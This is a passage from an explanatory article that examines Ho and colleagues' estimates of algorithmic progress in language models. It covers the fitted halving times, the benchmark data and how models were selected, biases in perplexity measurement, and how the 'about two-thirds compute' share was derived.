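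They also tried a simpler equation that uses total compute instead of separate terms for parameters and data. It gave halving times of only one to five months. They rejected it because it would predict the same loss for any two models with equal compute, even if one had a single parameter and 10²⁴ training tokens and the other a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens.

### Leaving out the irreducible loss

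The 15 candidate structures leave out E, the loss that even an ideal predictor would have. Ho and colleagues dropped this term because they had trouble estimating plausible values for it from their data and including it hardly changed the halving time. Adding E to model 7 changed the halving time from 6.1 to 5.4 months in the NeurIPS version and from 8.4 to 8.8 months in the March version.

This is a weak test, because the estimates of the irreducible loss, E, were zero or slightly negative. In the NeurIPS version, E was 0.000 for the benchmark WikiText-103 and −0.111 for WikiText-2. Irreducible loss cannot be negative, and a value of zero would mean that an ideal model could predict every word of the text with certainty. The refit therefore differed little from the original equation and cannot show what would happen with a realistic value of E.

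Leaving out E may also help explain why the exponents are so small. In the refitted Chinchilla law, E accounts for about 1.8 of Chinchilla's predicted loss of 1.97, and the exponents of about 0.35 apply only to the remainder. Without E, the exponents apply to the whole loss, which falls much more slowly in percentage terms. The yearly coefficients would shrink for the same reason. Since the halving time depends on the ratio between the exponents and the yearly coefficients, it could stay about right even if both are too small.

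Ho and colleagues gave little weight to this explanation because their exponents stayed about the same when they added E, but that refit estimated E at nearly zero. They suggested instead that the difference comes from the range of the data. About 80% of the models with known compute used between 4 × 10¹⁷ and 10²² FLOP. Over this range, the scaling laws of Kaplan and colleagues and of Hoffmann and colleagues have similar slopes, so they are hard to tell apart using these data.

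They summarise their result as a loss roughly proportional to C^(−1/20), close to the finding of Kaplan and colleagues. But if developers divide compute between model size and training data in the best way, the NeurIPS coefficients imply a much flatter curve, about C^(−0.022). A flatter curve makes the estimated halving time shorter, because developers need more doublings of compute to match a year of algorithmic progress.

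### Better use of parameters or of data

In the worked example, all the progress comes from better use of data, while the use of parameters gets very slightly worse. The March version also attributes most of the progress to better use of data. Its coefficients imply that effective data doubled every nine months and effective parameters only about every 12 years. For image classifiers, by contrast, *Revisiting algorithmic progress* attributes more than 75% of the progress to better use of compute.

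The language results do not provide good evidence for this split. Model 8 assumes that only the use of data improved, and model 9 assumes that only the use of parameters did. They predicted the held-out losses about equally well, with model 9 slightly ahead, so cross-validation gives no reason to attribute the progress to data. When Ho and colleagues refitted model 7 to resampled data, α_year tended to be lower when β_year was higher. Progress can shift from one term to the other without much effect on the model's predictions.

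Anson Ho, one of the two lead authors, later described the split between data and parameters as unreliable. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), he wrote that small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes shifted most of the gains to parameters. He found the estimate for total compute efficiency "a lot more stable". T_C adds the two growth rates, so an error that moves progress from data to parameters can partly cancel out.

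### The estimates in the two versions

Because no structure was clearly best, Ho and colleagues also combined the halving times from several equations. For the March version, they pooled the ten specifications with the lowest errors. For the NeurIPS version, they pooled one specification for each structure, using the regularisation that worked best for it, to better represent the disagreement among structures. In its summary of the March version, Epoch AI acknowledges that the data were compatible with a wide range of values.

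| Version | Preferred equation (model 7) | Several equations combined |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | 8.4 months | 7.8 months |
| NeurIPS 2024 | 6.1 months | 7.5 months |

These figures are medians. A graph in the NeurIPS version has the labels for 6.1 and 7.5 swapped, but the text and a footnote agree with the table.

The combined estimate hardly changed, while the preferred estimate fell by more than a quarter. The compute needed for a fixed loss falls 2.7-fold each year if the halving time is 8.4 months, and 3.9-fold if it is 6.1 months. Over nine years, the total reduction would be about 7,400-fold at the slower rate and about 210,000-fold at the faster one.

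Ho and colleagues attribute the change partly to correcting errors in the data during a second review. In the March version, α_year was 0.004, α_param 0.068, β_year 0.036 and β_data 0.040, which gives a halving time of 8.7 months by the same formula. The yearly progress in using data, β_year, hardly changed between the versions, but the effect of having more data, β_data, fell from 0.040 to 0.030. If β_data had stayed at 0.040, the other NeurIPS coefficients would give a halving time of 8.9 months.

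The estimate is shorter because extra training data appeared less useful, so the same yearly improvement was equivalent to a larger increase in training data. The revised data did not show models improving much faster from year to year. A change of 0.010 in one small exponent moved the halving time by more than two months. Ho told MIT's computer science and AI laboratory (CSAIL) that a lack of good data could make the model "hard to fit".

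Parker Whitfill, another researcher who has estimated algorithmic progress, later found a bug in the study's code. According to Epoch AI, the bug did not change the numbers much.

### Checking the estimate directly

Ho and colleagues also estimated the halving time without the scaling law. They chose a well-known model, found other models with about the same loss, and plotted the compute each used against its publication date. The slope of a straight line through these points gives the halving time for that level of performance.

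| Reference model | March 2024 | NeurIPS 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Megatron-LM | 14.9 months | 11.7 months |
| GPT-2 | 5.9 months | – |
| Gopher | 6.9 months | – |
| ALiBi | – | 16.6 months |

The March results fall on both sides of the preferred equation's estimate of 8.4 months. Both NeurIPS results are much longer than that version's estimate of 6.1 months, and imply that the compute needed fell by a factor of about two or less each year. Ho and colleagues point out that these two results are consistent with the combined estimate's 90% interval of 1.7 to 22.5 months, but both are outside the interval for model 7, which ends at 11.3 months.

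Ho and colleagues do not rely on this method, because the result depends on which reference model is chosen. In the March version, the longest halving time was 2.5 times the shortest. The method also requires later models that match the reference model's loss and have known training compute, and there are few of these. In the NeurIPS version, one graph has only seven named models and the other has only six.

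Those two graphs may not represent different levels of performance. The paper gives losses of 2.87–3.06 for the Megatron-LM comparison and 1.18–1.34 for the ALiBi comparison, yet three models appear in both. The ALiBi range is probably in base-10 logarithms. If so, it corresponds to losses of about 2.7–3.1, which includes the Megatron-LM range, and the difference between 11.7 and 16.6 months would then come mainly from which few models each graph includes.

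In his 2026 post for Epoch AI, Ho notes that such comparisons sometimes produce absurd results because their samples are small. One from another study implied a 30,000-fold gain in efficiency in one year. Fitting an equation to all the models avoids depending on a handful of points, but the result then depends on the accuracy of the assumed relationship between compute, performance and time. The direct comparisons make fewer such assumptions. They are too noisy to replace the estimate of 6.1 months, but they suggest that the true halving time could be considerably longer.

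## Which benchmarks and models went into the language-model data

The estimated halving time depends on which published results Ho and colleagues included. They looked for papers that reported perplexity on the Penn Treebank, WikiText-2 or WikiText-103 benchmarks. They found about 410 models in 226 papers from 2012 to 2023, and used about 231 of these models in the analysis. They measured the perplexity of 25 models themselves and took the other results as published.

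### The three benchmarks

Each benchmark has a training text that developers can train a model on and a separate test text for measuring its perplexity. Penn Treebank is the smallest benchmark. Its usual version has 929,000 words for training and 82,000 for testing, according to *Language modeling*, NLP-progress' list of published results. Mikolov and colleagues, who prepared this version in 2011, changed all letters to lower case, removed punctuation and replaced every number with the letter N. They kept the 10,000 most frequent words and replaced all the others with a single marker for unknown words, so a model tested on Penn Treebank only has to predict that some rare word comes next, not which one.

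The WikiText benchmarks contain Wikipedia articles that the site's editors rated "Good" or "Featured". They keep capital letters, punctuation and numbers, as Salesforce's *The WikiText Long Term Dependency Language Modeling Dataset* explains.

| Benchmark | Size relative to Penn Treebank | Typical vocabulary | Test text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank | 1 | 10,000 | Its own |
| WikiText-2 | Over 2 | 22,000 | Wikipedia articles |
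| WikiText-103 | Over 110 | 268,000 | The same articles as WikiText-2 |

WikiText-2 and WikiText-103 have different training texts and vocabularies but the same test text, so the three benchmarks provide only two test texts. A perplexity of 30 on one benchmark is not equivalent to 30 on another, so the preferred equation has separate constants for each benchmark.

Ho and colleagues chose these benchmarks because the texts are high quality and researchers had used them for many years. The same tests could cover both the recurrent networks of the early 2010s and the transformers of the 2020s. Many papers reported perplexity, which provided enough results for a statistical study. The natural logarithm of perplexity is the loss in the scaling law, so the researchers could use published results directly in their equation.

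### What the benchmarks leave out

Perplexity on these texts measures how well a model predicts ordinary prose. Models learn to do this during pre-training, from a large collection of text. Developers can then improve a model in other ways, such as fine-tuning it or prompting it to write out its reasoning step by step. Ho and colleagues call such methods post-training enhancements and exclude them, although these methods can greatly improve a model's programming or mathematics. Their halving time therefore describes progress in pre-training only, and gives little information about how fast algorithms improved on other tasks.

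A commenter on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, argued that perplexity alone is no longer a justified measure because developers have shifted their efforts towards reasoning and only pre-training lowers perplexity. The objection is weaker for models published before 2023, when most of the improvement came from pre-training, but it is a good reason not to apply the estimated rate to later models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* instead combines scores from many different tests.

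The data also leave out many of the most capable commercial models, because the equation requires a model's size and amount of training data. For example, Ho and colleagues could cite only rumours about the design of OpenAI's GPT-4. About 90% of the models with known training compute used less than 1.1 × 10²² FLOP, roughly a thousandth of the 10²⁵ FLOP the paper gives for the leading models of the time. If companies kept their best methods secret, estimates based on published models would understate algorithmic progress at the largest scale.

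### From 410 models to 231

About 370 of the 410 models had a known perplexity, size, publication date and amount of training data. The paper does not fully explain how this number fell to 231. A limit of three models per paper removed about 50 models according to the main text and about 35 according to an appendix. Ho and colleagues removed other models for using certain techniques.

Ho and colleagues estimated some of the remaining information. If a paper did not report a model's size but followed a well-known design, they used the size of the earlier model with that design. For some recurrent networks, they calculated the number of parameters from the number and size of the layers. Random errors in such estimates tend to make the measured effect of scale too small, so part of the benefit of larger models can appear to be algorithmic progress.

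The final data include 103 transformers and 127 other models, mostly recurrent networks. A recurrent network processes a text one token at a time and carries forward a summary of the text so far. The most common recurrent network in the data is the LSTM (long short-term memory). A transformer can instead draw directly on any earlier token within its context, the stretch of text it can use at once.

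Few of the models date from before 2017, and the earliest with known training compute is from 2014, so the estimate for 2012 to 2023 depends heavily on the last six or seven years. The models from before 2017 all use designs other than the transformer, which researchers introduced that year.

### How the selection rules could affect the result

When a paper reported several models, Ho and colleagues included an additional model only if it used a different benchmark, was very different in size or used a substantially different algorithm. From papers with ten or more models, they included only some, preferring those with the lowest perplexity in each category. They also left out minor variations that did not change the number of parameters.

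Choosing the lowest perplexity favours models that were well tuned or did well by luck. This does not distort the trend if it lowers perplexity equally in every year. But if later papers tried more versions of each model, the selection would have lowered their perplexities more, and algorithms would appear to have improved faster than they did.

The limit of three models per paper prevents a few papers with many models from dominating the result. The paper that introduced Meta's OPT models, for example, had originally supplied 14. But the limit also removes useful comparisons between models of different sizes from the same paper. These models usually share their algorithms and publication date, so differences among them are good evidence of the effect of scale alone. With fewer such comparisons, the equation relies more on differences between papers, where newer algorithms and greater scale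 often appear together. This makes the estimate less certain and could move the halving time in either direction.

Ho and colleagues also excluded models that used any of five groups of techniques, because they expected these models to follow different scaling laws. They do not estimate how these exclusions affected the halving time, but the way each technique works suggests the likely direction of the effect.

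| Excluded technique | How it works | Likely effect of the exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | The model looks up passages in a stored collection of text | Progress looks slower, because retrieval lets a small model make better predictions |
| Compression or pruning | Developers shrink a model after training it | Avoids exaggerating progress, because the small model has benefited from the larger one's training |
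| Distillation | A model learns to imitate another model, usually a larger one | Avoids exaggerating progress, because the equation would not count the compute used for the other model |
| Architecture search | A program tries out many designs | Progress looks slower if the search finds better designs, but the compute used for the search goes uncounted |
| Cache | The model raises the probability of words that have appeared recently | Depends on whether early or late models used caches more often |

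Retrieval and architecture search are real innovations, so a study of all algorithmic progress should include them in some form. Excluding pruned and distilled models is easier to defend, because compute estimated from their final size and training data would be misleadingly low. Together, the exclusions probably make measured progress slower, though some of the missing gains would have been false.

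### Differences in how researchers measured perplexity

Two models can have different perplexities on the same benchmark because their developers tested them differently. Ho and colleagues removed results from non-standard tests, but many papers did not give enough detail to check this. The team lists several differences in testing and cites experiments that measured how much these can change perplexity. For comparison, they estimate that a year of algorithmic progress lowers perplexity by about 10%.

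| Difference | Effect on perplexity | Equivalent years of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting sub-words instead of words, in one LSTM | About 30% lower | 3.4 |
| Adding Wikipedia and other high-quality text to the training data, in one transformer | 32% lower | 3.7 |
| Undoing odd formatting in WikiText-103 | About 10% lower | 1.0 |
| Moving the test window in larger steps | Up to about 10% higher | 0.9 in the opposite direction |

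The first row comes from an experiment by Wang, Li and Smola (2019), who changed an LSTM's vocabulary from whole words to sub-words, or pieces of words, without changing its design. Splitting words can lower the perplexity per token even if a model predicts the text no better. For example, if a model gives the correct word a probability of 1 in 100, the perplexity is 100 per word. If that word is split into two tokens and the model gives each a probability of 1 in 10, the perplexity is only 10 per token. Researchers can convert the result back to words, but readers cannot safely compare two papers unless both state their unit. Ho and colleagues expect the change to sub-words to appear as a single shift around the time of OpenAI's first GPT model, which would make later algorithms look better than they were.

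Training data can have a similarly large effect. Gao and colleagues (2020) trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model similar in design to GPT-3 on different text collections of equal size. Its perplexity on WikiText was 5.59 when the collection included Wikipedia and other high-quality sources, compared with 8.27 without them. Some of this difference may reflect generally better data, which the study counts as algorithmic progress. But part of it arises because the training text resembled the test, which doesn't show that the model had improved at predicting other kinds of text. GPT-2, which was not trained on Wikipedia, therefore looks worse on WikiText than a similar model that was.

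The training data can also bias the result the other way. Developers of early models often trained them only on the benchmark's own training text, which closely resembles the test text. This gave those models an advantage over models trained on general internet text, and would make later progress look smaller. Ho and colleagues expect the effect to be minor because they say most of their models had trained on larger collections. That is hard to reconcile with their own figures. More than half the models are not transformers, and about 85% had trained on the benchmark's training text, although some of these could have trained on larger collections as well.

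The 10% figure for formatting comes from GPT-2's developers, who reversed some changes that earlier processing had made to WikiText-103. Adapting a model during the test, which NLP-progress calls dynamic evaluation, can have a similarly large effect. The model adjusts to the test text it has already seen and can then predict the rest better. Caches work similarly, but the list of excluded techniques includes caches and not dynamic evaluation. Ho and colleagues expect differences in formatting and adaptation to act mostly as random noise, though these differences would exaggerate progress if the better methods became more common over time.

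The last row of the table concerns texts that are too long for a model to process at once. The tester moves a window through the text in steps of a fixed length, called the stride, and records the model's predictions at each step. A longer stride takes less compute, but the model must predict more tokens with little preceding text. Researchers used longer strides as models grew, which would make newer models look slightly worse and algorithmic progress look slower.

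### The effect of longer contexts

Longer contexts usually lower perplexity, because earlier parts of a text help predict what follows. Ho and colleagues combined data on how contexts had grown with two estimates of how context length affects loss. One estimate came from Kaplan and colleagues, and the other from Xiong and colleagues (2023), who studied versions of Meta's Llama 2. Ho and colleagues calculated that the yearly drop in loss from longer contexts was 10–60% as large as the drop from algorithmic progress.

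Whether this is a bias depends on why the contexts grew. New methods for handling long texts let developers build models with longer contexts, and Ho and colleagues regard this as a real and possibly important part of algorithmic progress. But testing the same model with more preceding text can also lower its perplexity, without any change to its algorithm. The study did not control for context length, so it cannot separate these two effects.

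If none of the gain from longer contexts counted as algorithmic progress, and the effect of scale stayed the same, the halving time would rise from 6.1 months to 6.8 months with 10% of the yearly gain removed, or to about 15 months with 60% removed. The 15-month figure is an extreme case, since at least some of that gain came from better methods.

### Could changes in testing explain the measured gain?

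Ho and colleagues argue that such differences do not seriously undermine their results. They consider the fall in perplexity, around 10% a year, much larger than changes in average testing practice could plausibly explain. This argument is convincing for random differences between papers, which make the estimate less precise but do not produce a steady trend. It is less convincing for changes that all favour newer models, because a single large change can look like several years of gradual progress.

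A rough calculation shows that the importance of these changes depends on how many models made them. If perplexity falls by 10% a year, it falls by 47% over six years, about the length of the period that most of the data cover. If every model had switched from words to sub-words during those years, with the same effect as in the LSTM experiment, that alone would have reduced perplexity by 30%, which is more than half of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. If every model had also started to train on Wikipedia and other high-quality text, with the effect that Gao and colleagues found, the two changes together would have reduced perplexity by 53%, more than the entire measured gain.

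The actual changes were much less complete, because most models tested on the same benchmark had vocabularies of similar size, and most had already trained on text from the same source as the test. If only a quarter of the later models had benefited from the change to sub-words, that change would account for about 14% of the six-year gain. Each experiment used only one model, so the effects may be smaller in other models.

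Changes in testing are therefore unlikely to explain the whole gain, but they could explain a substantial part of it. If they accounted for a quarter of it, for example, the halving time would be 8.1 months instead of 6.1. Measuring the actual share would require knowing how many models used each procedure each year, which the published papers often do not report.

### Results with other samples and definitions

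Ho and colleagues refitted their preferred equation using different selections of models and different definitions of training data. The table compares the results from the NeurIPS version with those from March 2024, before they corrected errors in the data. All times are in months. The NeurIPS version gives 95% intervals for some estimates and 90% intervals, which are normally narrower for the same estimate, for others.

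| Change to the analysis | NeurIPS halving time | NeurIPS interval | March halving time and 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.1 | 3.3 to 11.3 (90%), 2.6 to 14.8 (95%) | 8.4 (4.5 to 14.3) |
| Only models trained on the benchmark's training text and not its test text | 5.7 | 1.7 to 12.6 (90%) | – |
| Adding an effect of vocabulary size | 5.5 | 2.6 to 11.8 (90%) | 8.0 (4.0 to 17.1) |
| Allowing for similarities between models from the same paper | 4.5 | 1.5 to 9.9 (90%) | 8.1 (2.9 to 13.8) |
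| Counting tokens seen and dropping models with unknown epochs | 3.0 | 0.9 to 22.0 (95%) | 3.5 (1.4 to 20.9) |
| Counting tokens seen and assuming one epoch if unknown | 1.7 | −7.3 to 20.2 (95%) | 9.1 (4.8 to 16.9) |
| Giving repeated tokens less weight and dropping models with unknown epochs | 3.4 | 0.9 to 10.9 (95%) | 5.7 (1.7 to 28.0) |
| Giving repeated tokens less weight and assuming one epoch if unknown | 5.8 | 2.4 to 16.4 (95%) | 9.2 (4.8 to 18.1) |
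| Only models that are not transformers | Not reported | −11.7 to 8.0 (90%) | 8.8 (−30.6 to 34.8) |

In the NeurIPS version, every alternative fit with a reported halving time gives a shorter one than the main estimate, which implies that compute contributed a smaller share of progress. But none of these fits corrects for formatting, dynamic evaluation or context length, which could make algorithms appear to improve faster than they did. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that the true halving time is short.

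The refit in the second row excludes models that had trained on the benchmark's test text. Such models may have partly memorized the text, which would make their perplexity unrealistically low. Ho and colleagues found that 85% of the models had trained only on the benchmark's training text and about 2% on neither the training nor the test text. The remaining 13% or so had trained on both. Excluding them changed the halving time only from 6.1 to 5.7 months, so they do not seem to have produced the main result.

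The vocabulary refit adds a term proportional to the logarithm of the vocabulary size. It predicted held-out results about as well as the preferred equation and hardly changed the halving time. Ho and colleagues take this as some evidence that differences in tokenization do not matter much. However, vocabularies varied little within each benchmark, so the refit was a weak test. Vocabulary size also does not reliably indicate whether a model uses sub-words, since a sub-word vocabulary of 50,000 would be larger than usual for Penn Treebank but smaller than usual for WikiText-103.

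Models from the same paper tend to share code, data processing and tuning, so their results are not fully independent. Ho and colleagues limited the data to three models per paper, but as an alternative they included all the models and estimated the correlation between the errors of models from the same paper. It was about 0.45, which they describe as not very strong. By a standard formula, n models whose errors have a correlation of ρ provide as much information about an average as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent models. At 0.45, the 14 OPT models would count as about two independent models, and three models from one paper would count as about 1.6. The formula applies less well to estimates of the effect of scale, because comparisons within a paper are especially useful for those.

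### Counting text that a model reads more than once

The largest changes in the halving time came from different definitions of training data. The main analysis counts each training text once. A model trained on Penn Treebank for 100 epochs processes about 93 million words, but the equation includes only 929,000. Some papers in the data reported between 100 and 1,000 epochs. A second definition, "tokens seen", counts every repetition. It measures training compute more accurately, but treats the hundredth reading of a sentence as equally useful to the first. Muennighoff and colleagues (2023) found that the benefit of repetition falls sharply after about four epochs, so Ho and colleagues tried a third definition that gives repeated tokens less weight.

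The number of epochs was unknown for about 100 models. Dropping these models removes more than 40% of the data, but assuming they trained for one epoch can be badly wrong for those trained on small benchmarks. For the model in the Penn Treebank example, this assumption would understate the number of tokens seen in training by a factor of 100.

The "tokens seen" estimate of 3.0 months also comes from implausible coefficients. They imply that better algorithms increased effective data roughly 50-fold each year while effective parameters shrank by about 41% a year. When unknown epoch counts were set to one, the halving time was 9.1 months in the March version and 1.7 months after the data corrections. Ho and colleagues first concluded that their result was robust to the definition of training data, but in the NeurIPS version they called these estimates highly noisy and suggested that assuming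 one epoch might be a poor choice.

A negative halving time means that algorithms got worse. The halving time is the inverse of a growth rate, so it becomes extremely long as progress approaches zero, while a value just above zero means extremely fast progress. The interval from −7.3 to 20.2 months therefore does not imply that the true value is probably near the middle. Its negative lower end means that at least 2.5% of the bootstrap resamples implied worsening algorithms, and Ho and colleagues report no statistically significant gain in efficiency under this definition.

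The refit without transformers also gave no usable estimate. It used only about half the data, and at least 5% of its resamples implied that algorithms had become less efficient. The data therefore cannot show whether recurrent networks and other older designs improved steadily on their own. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the efficiency gain it accounts for to the change from LSTMs to transformers. If so, an equation with a constant yearly rate would spread the effect of that change over the whole period, including years before the transformer existed.

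## How the halving time became "about two-thirds compute"

Ho and colleagues compared their estimated rate of algorithmic progress with the growth from 2014 to 2023 in physical compute, the training compute that developers actually used. They concluded that effective compute had grown about 22-billion-fold, and that "slightly under two-thirds" of this growth came from physical compute. They give no exact percentage, but their figures imply a log share for compute of between 56% and 62%, depending on which of three figures for the growth of physical compute one uses.

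### From 7.5 months to 22,000-fold

For algorithms, Ho and colleagues used the 7.5-month halving time they had obtained by combining several equations. They started in 2014, the year of the earliest model whose training compute they knew. The 108 months from 2014 to 2023 allow 14.4 halvings, and 2^14.4 is about 22,000. If the trend held throughout, a developer in 2023 could match a 2014 model with about 1/22,000 of its training compute.

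The March 2024 version of the paper also gives a gain of 22,000, although its combined halving time of 7.8 months implies about 15,000. This discrepancy changes compute's share by only about one percentage point. Ho and colleagues did not use the 6.1 months from their preferred equation, which would have changed the share more because it implies a gain of about 210,000.

### Three figures for physical compute

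The estimate of growth in physical compute comes from *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022), which estimated the training compute of 123 milestone AI systems, the oldest from 1952. Before 2010, training compute doubled roughly every 20 months. From 2010 to 2022, it doubled every 5.7 months for most systems, with an interval of 4.3 to 9.0 months.

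Sevilla and colleagues fitted a separate trend to 16 very large systems, starting with the Go-playing program AlphaGo in late 2015. These systems used 10 to 100 times as much compute as the main trend predicted, but their compute grew more slowly, doubling every 9.9 months. The researchers were not confident that the two groups were distinct, but they used the distinction to explain why earlier estimates disagreed so much. Amodei and Hernandez had found that compute doubled every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018, while Lyzhov had found that it took more than two years to double between 2018 and 2020. Both analyses fitted a single trend to a small number of models.

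Ho and colleagues summarise the evidence as showing that physical compute doubled "roughly every 6 months", which over nine years makes 18 doublings, or 260,000-fold growth. But they also write that it grew about a million-fold, and their graph of the same period shows 17 million-fold growth. The table gives compute's log share for each of these three growth figures, first with the halving time they used and then with the one from their preferred equation. The percentages are calculated from these figures and do not appear in the paper.

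| Figure for physical compute | Growth, 2014–2023 | Implied doubling time | Compute's share (7.5-month halving time) | Compute's share (6.1-month halving time) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every six months | 260,000-fold | 6.0 months | 56% | 50% |
| The paper's text | 1 million-fold | 5.4 months | 58% | 53% |
| The paper's graph | 17 million-fold | 4.5 months | 62% | 58% |

The length of the period cancels out of this calculation. If H is the halving time for algorithms and T is the doubling time of physical compute, then

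log share of compute = H / (H + T).

With H = 7.5 and T = 6, this gives 7.5/13.5, or 56%. The 3.4-month doubling time of Amodei and Hernandez would give 69%.

A million-fold increase over nine years is plausible, although doubling every six months would not produce one. Epoch AI later fitted a trend to 428 notable models published since 2010 and found that training compute grew 4.7-fold a year, which compounds to 1.1 million-fold in nine years.

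The graph's higher figure comes from a sharp rise in the physical compute line around 2018 and 2019, after which the line returns to its earlier slope. Ho and colleagues say they based the line on doubling times from Sevilla and colleagues, but they do not explain the size of the jump. The final value is about 65 times what six-month doublings alone would give. That is within the 10- to 100-fold gap that Sevilla and colleagues found between very large systems and the rest, so the jump probably represents language models moving into the very large group.

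The phrase "slightly under two-thirds" appears in the text with the million-fold figure, which implies 58%, but it fits the graph's 62% better. To supply exactly two-thirds, compute would have had to grow by the square of the efficiency gain, or about 480 million-fold.

Later summaries rounded compute's share up. Epoch AI's summary of the study says algorithms contributed "roughly half as much" as compute scaling, which gives compute two-thirds of the total. On the same logarithmic scale, the ratio is 60% in the graph and 72% in the text. A 2024 Epoch AI article on training compute attributes about two-thirds of the improvement in language models' performance to greater scale. But two-thirds is a share on the logarithmic scale, not a share of performance. Ho and colleagues say that their Shapley shares for performance, which gave compute 60–95%, only "weakly support" the simpler picture.

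### Which models' compute to count

The halving time describes language models, but Sevilla and colleagues also included image classifiers, game-playing programs and other systems. Epoch AI's 2024 article had three times as many compute estimates and measured growth separately for several groups. The shares below again come from arithmetic and assume a 7.5-month halving time for algorithms throughout.

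| Models | Yearly growth in training compute | Compute's log share |
|---|---|---|
| Notable AI models, 2010–2024 | 4.1-fold | 56% |
| AI models among the ten largest when released, 2010–2024 | 5.3-fold | 60% |
| Notable language models, June 2017–May 2024 | 9.5-fold | 67% |
| Language models among the ten largest when released, mid-2020–May 2024 | 5.0-fold | 59% |

Of these rates, only the 9.5-fold growth gives compute two-thirds of the total. Epoch AI attributes this growth to language models catching up with the largest AI systems, because the first transformers used far less compute than the largest systems of the time and language models didn't close the gap until around 2020. It therefore advises against treating 9.5-fold growth as the normal pace for AI.

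However, the catch-up should count when dividing up past progress in language models, because developers did train them with much more compute, even though other fields had reached that scale earlier. This is a reason to prefer the graph's 17 million-fold growth to a steady doubling every six months. But the 9.5-fold rate begins only in June 2017, because Epoch AI had little data on earlier language models, so it cannot show how fast their compute grew during the first three years of the period.

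Comparing individual models does not settle compute's share either, because models published in 2014 differed so much in training compute. Epoch AI's list of notable models includes two small-to-large extremes from that year: SPN-4+KN5, a small language model that used 4.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, and SNM-skip, which used 3.0 × 10²⁰. GPT-4, released in March 2023, used an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵. Compute grew 480 million-fold from SPN-4+KN5 to GPT-4, which puts compute's share at 68% if the halving time was 7.5 months over the same interval. Starting from SNM-skip, compute grew only 70,000-fold, and the same halving time gives a share of 55%.

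Two-thirds is therefore near the top of the range that these compute figures support. A compute share of around 60% fits them better, and using the 6.1-month halving time would lower the share further. Uncertainty in the halving time widens the range.

### Faster than Moore's law, but a smaller contribution

Ho and colleagues report that algorithms improved much faster than Moore's law, and also that compute contributed more than algorithms. Both findings can hold because training compute grew faster than Moore's law, which people often use as shorthand for the growth of computing power. The law describes the transistor density of chips, which doubles about every two years. Training compute also depends on how many chips a developer uses and for how long, and both increased greatly.

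The next table shows how small compute's share would have been if compute had grown only through better hardware. The rate for chip speed comes from Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023), which studied 47 machine-learning chips. It also found that chips ran about ten times faster when developers switched from 32-bit numbers to 16-bit numbers processed by specialised circuits. The rate for performance per dollar comes from Epoch AI's study of graphics processors. The growth over nine years and the shares are calculated from these rates, using a 7.5-month halving time for algorithms.

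| Source of growth in compute | Doubling time | Growth over nine years | Compute's log share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moore's law | 2 years | 23-fold | 24% |
| Chip speed, with the same number format | 2.3 years | 15-fold | 21% |
| Chip speed, plus the switch to 16-bit numbers | – | 150-fold | 33% |
| Chip performance per dollar | About 2.5 years | 12-fold | 20% |
| All sources | 6 months | 260,000-fold | 56% |

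Even including the switch to 16-bit numbers, better chips account for only 150-fold growth, far less than the 22,000-fold gain attributed to algorithms. Compute's total contribution is larger only because developers also bought or rented more chips and ran them for longer.

Epoch AI found that in the largest training runs since 2018, chip speed grew 1.41-fold a year, the number of chips 1.69-fold and the length of training 1.53-fold. On a log scale, faster chips accounted for just over a quarter of the growth in compute, additional chips for about two-fifths and longer training for about a third. If these proportions held from 2014 to 2023 and compute's overall share was 58%, faster chips would account for only about 15% of the growth in effective compute, and algorithms for 42%, nearly three times as much.

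Spending data lead to a similar conclusion. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the cost of the most compute-intensive training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.0 to 3.1. Epoch AI's 2024 article puts the growth in compute for the largest models at about 4.2-fold a year after 2018. These rates imply that higher spending supplied roughly 60% of the growth in compute on a log scale, and cheaper computation supplied the rest. This split is approximate because the periods and models do not match exactly.

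Spending's share of the growth in compute may have risen since. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the compute used to train the leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year. At those rates, higher spending accounts for more than three-quarters of the growth in compute. If developers' budgets had stayed constant from 2014 to 2023, the same improvements in algorithms would have accounted for most of the progress.

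### No one has observed a 22,000-fold gain

Ho and colleagues call their calculation a "naive extrapolation". They did not find a 22,000-fold gain, or even a 10,000-fold one, anywhere in their data. They consider this unsurprising, because early researchers were unlikely to have trained language models with very large amounts of compute.

Such a gain would be hard to observe. Seq2Seq, a translation model from 2014, used about 5.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. A developer with algorithms 22,000 times as efficient would need only about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP to match it, and only a few of the language models on Epoch AI's list used so little. The opposite comparison is even less practical, because researchers in 2014 would have needed 2.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to match a 2023 model that used 10²², about ten times what GPT-4 used nine years later.

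The lack of direct observations is therefore weak evidence against the estimate, but it also means the data cannot confirm it. The largest saving Hernandez and Brown reported for language was a 61-fold fall over three years in the compute needed for English-to-French translation. A halving time of 7.5 months would produce a 28-fold fall in that time, so the assumed rate is not implausibly fast over a short period. But a 22,000-fold saving would require similar savings to compound for nine years.

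Ho and colleagues also doubt the calculation's assumption that algorithmic gains are the same at every scale. Some older techniques may stop helping as models grow, and some newer ones may do little for small models. They say their work provides no compelling evidence that an extremely small model combining all the modern techniques could match a much larger one.

If the true gain from algorithms was smaller, compute's share would be larger. With million-fold growth in physical compute, a 1,000-fold gain from algorithms would make compute's share two-thirds, compared with 58% for a 22,000-fold gain. The share is calculated from the logarithms of the two gains, so this 22-fold difference in the algorithmic gain changes it by less than nine percentage points.

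## How the shares change with the models and years compared

The log share of around 60% describes the whole period from 2014 to 2023. The better-known figures, 60–95% for compute and 5–40% for algorithms, come from a separate calculation. Ho and colleagues formed 12 pairs of an earlier and a later model from six language models, and used their fitted equation to divide the fall in perplexity within each pair between compute and algorithms. The figures are the ranges of the Shapley shares across the 12 pairs.

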